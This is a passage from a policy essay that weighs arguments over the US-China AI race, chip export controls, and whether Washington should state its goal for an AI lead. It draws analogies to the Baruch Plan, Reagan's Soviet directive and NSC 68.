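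A second argument concerns the effects of race talk at home. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that little evidence showed China racing the United States for decisive AI dominance. He warned that acting as if it were could start such a race and make cooperation on safety harder. Ryan Hass, the host of Brookings' *The Beijing Brief*, observed in 2026 that the Trump administration often used the race to explain its drive for more energy and its limits on regulating AI companies.

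Alvin Wang Graylin dismissed the common belief that China would not slow down if America did in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Robert Wright, interviewed by Lawfare, called racing toward superintelligence dangerously destabilising.

These critics object more to the race itself than to its unstated end, but the two are connected because a race with no end gives officials a permanent reason to put speed first, as Hegseth's AI strategy did. Their argument is weakest in its evidence about China. The Chinese government's aims may have changed since 2025, and nobody has tested Graylin's claim by slowing down.

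A third argument, and the most convincing, is about incentives. Reagan's directive paired penalties for bad behaviour with benefits for restraint to influence Soviet leaders during a change of leadership. China, by contrast, doesn't know what, if anything, it could do to have the chip controls lifted. Supporters of denial can answer that the controls are meant to slow China, not to persuade it. That is a fair answer while the controls work, but it means Washington gets no change in Chinese behaviour from them before Chinese factories catch up.

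### The case that silence is prudent

Buchanan defended the lack of a plan as "intellectual humility," arguing that a government should understand a technology before acting on it. Like Sullivan's uncertainty about the pace of progress, this is a reason not to fix a date or size for the lead. Baruch faced similar uncertainty, so he tied American concessions to stages of international control instead of dates. He also proposed "constant re-examination" of the line between dangerous and harmless atomic work.

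Another worry is that a rival will accept the promise without giving anything in return, then ask for more. Days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a plan that began with the American concession. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported that it would ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. Baruch had wanted effective controls in place first. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* notes that Stalin and his foreign minister did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls Baruch's plan revolutionary and records that it failed.

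The failure of the Baruch Plan shows that stating an end-state does not make a rival accept it. It is weaker evidence that stating one does harm. The United States kept making bombs while the talks failed, and the Soviet Union was building its own anyway and tested one in August 1949. Because Baruch's conditions were strict, the United States lost almost nothing when the Soviet Union refused his offer.

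Officials might also fear that talking about an end would weaken support before they reached it. Reagan's drafters shared this fear and warned against "unrealizable expectations" of quick progress. But they also thought the public had to understand and support the policy, and in the same paragraph they told officials to show credibly that the confrontation was not open-ended. They evidently thought voters would accept a long contest more readily if it had a purpose.

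The strongest argument for silence is that, if the real aim is permanent superiority, publishing it would alarm rivals more than vagueness does and make it harder for a later president to choose a milder aim. NSC 68 might have done more harm than good if the government had published it in 1950. But this argument only supports silence by a government whose intentions are worse than its public statements, not by one that would accept a settlement.

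The United States could also take a middle course and state a limit on how it would use its lead. For example, a president could promise not to use AI to threaten China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. That would leave the lead intact, require no date, and address one of the worst things a Chinese planner could fear. China would have trouble checking such a promise, and the next president could withdraw it.
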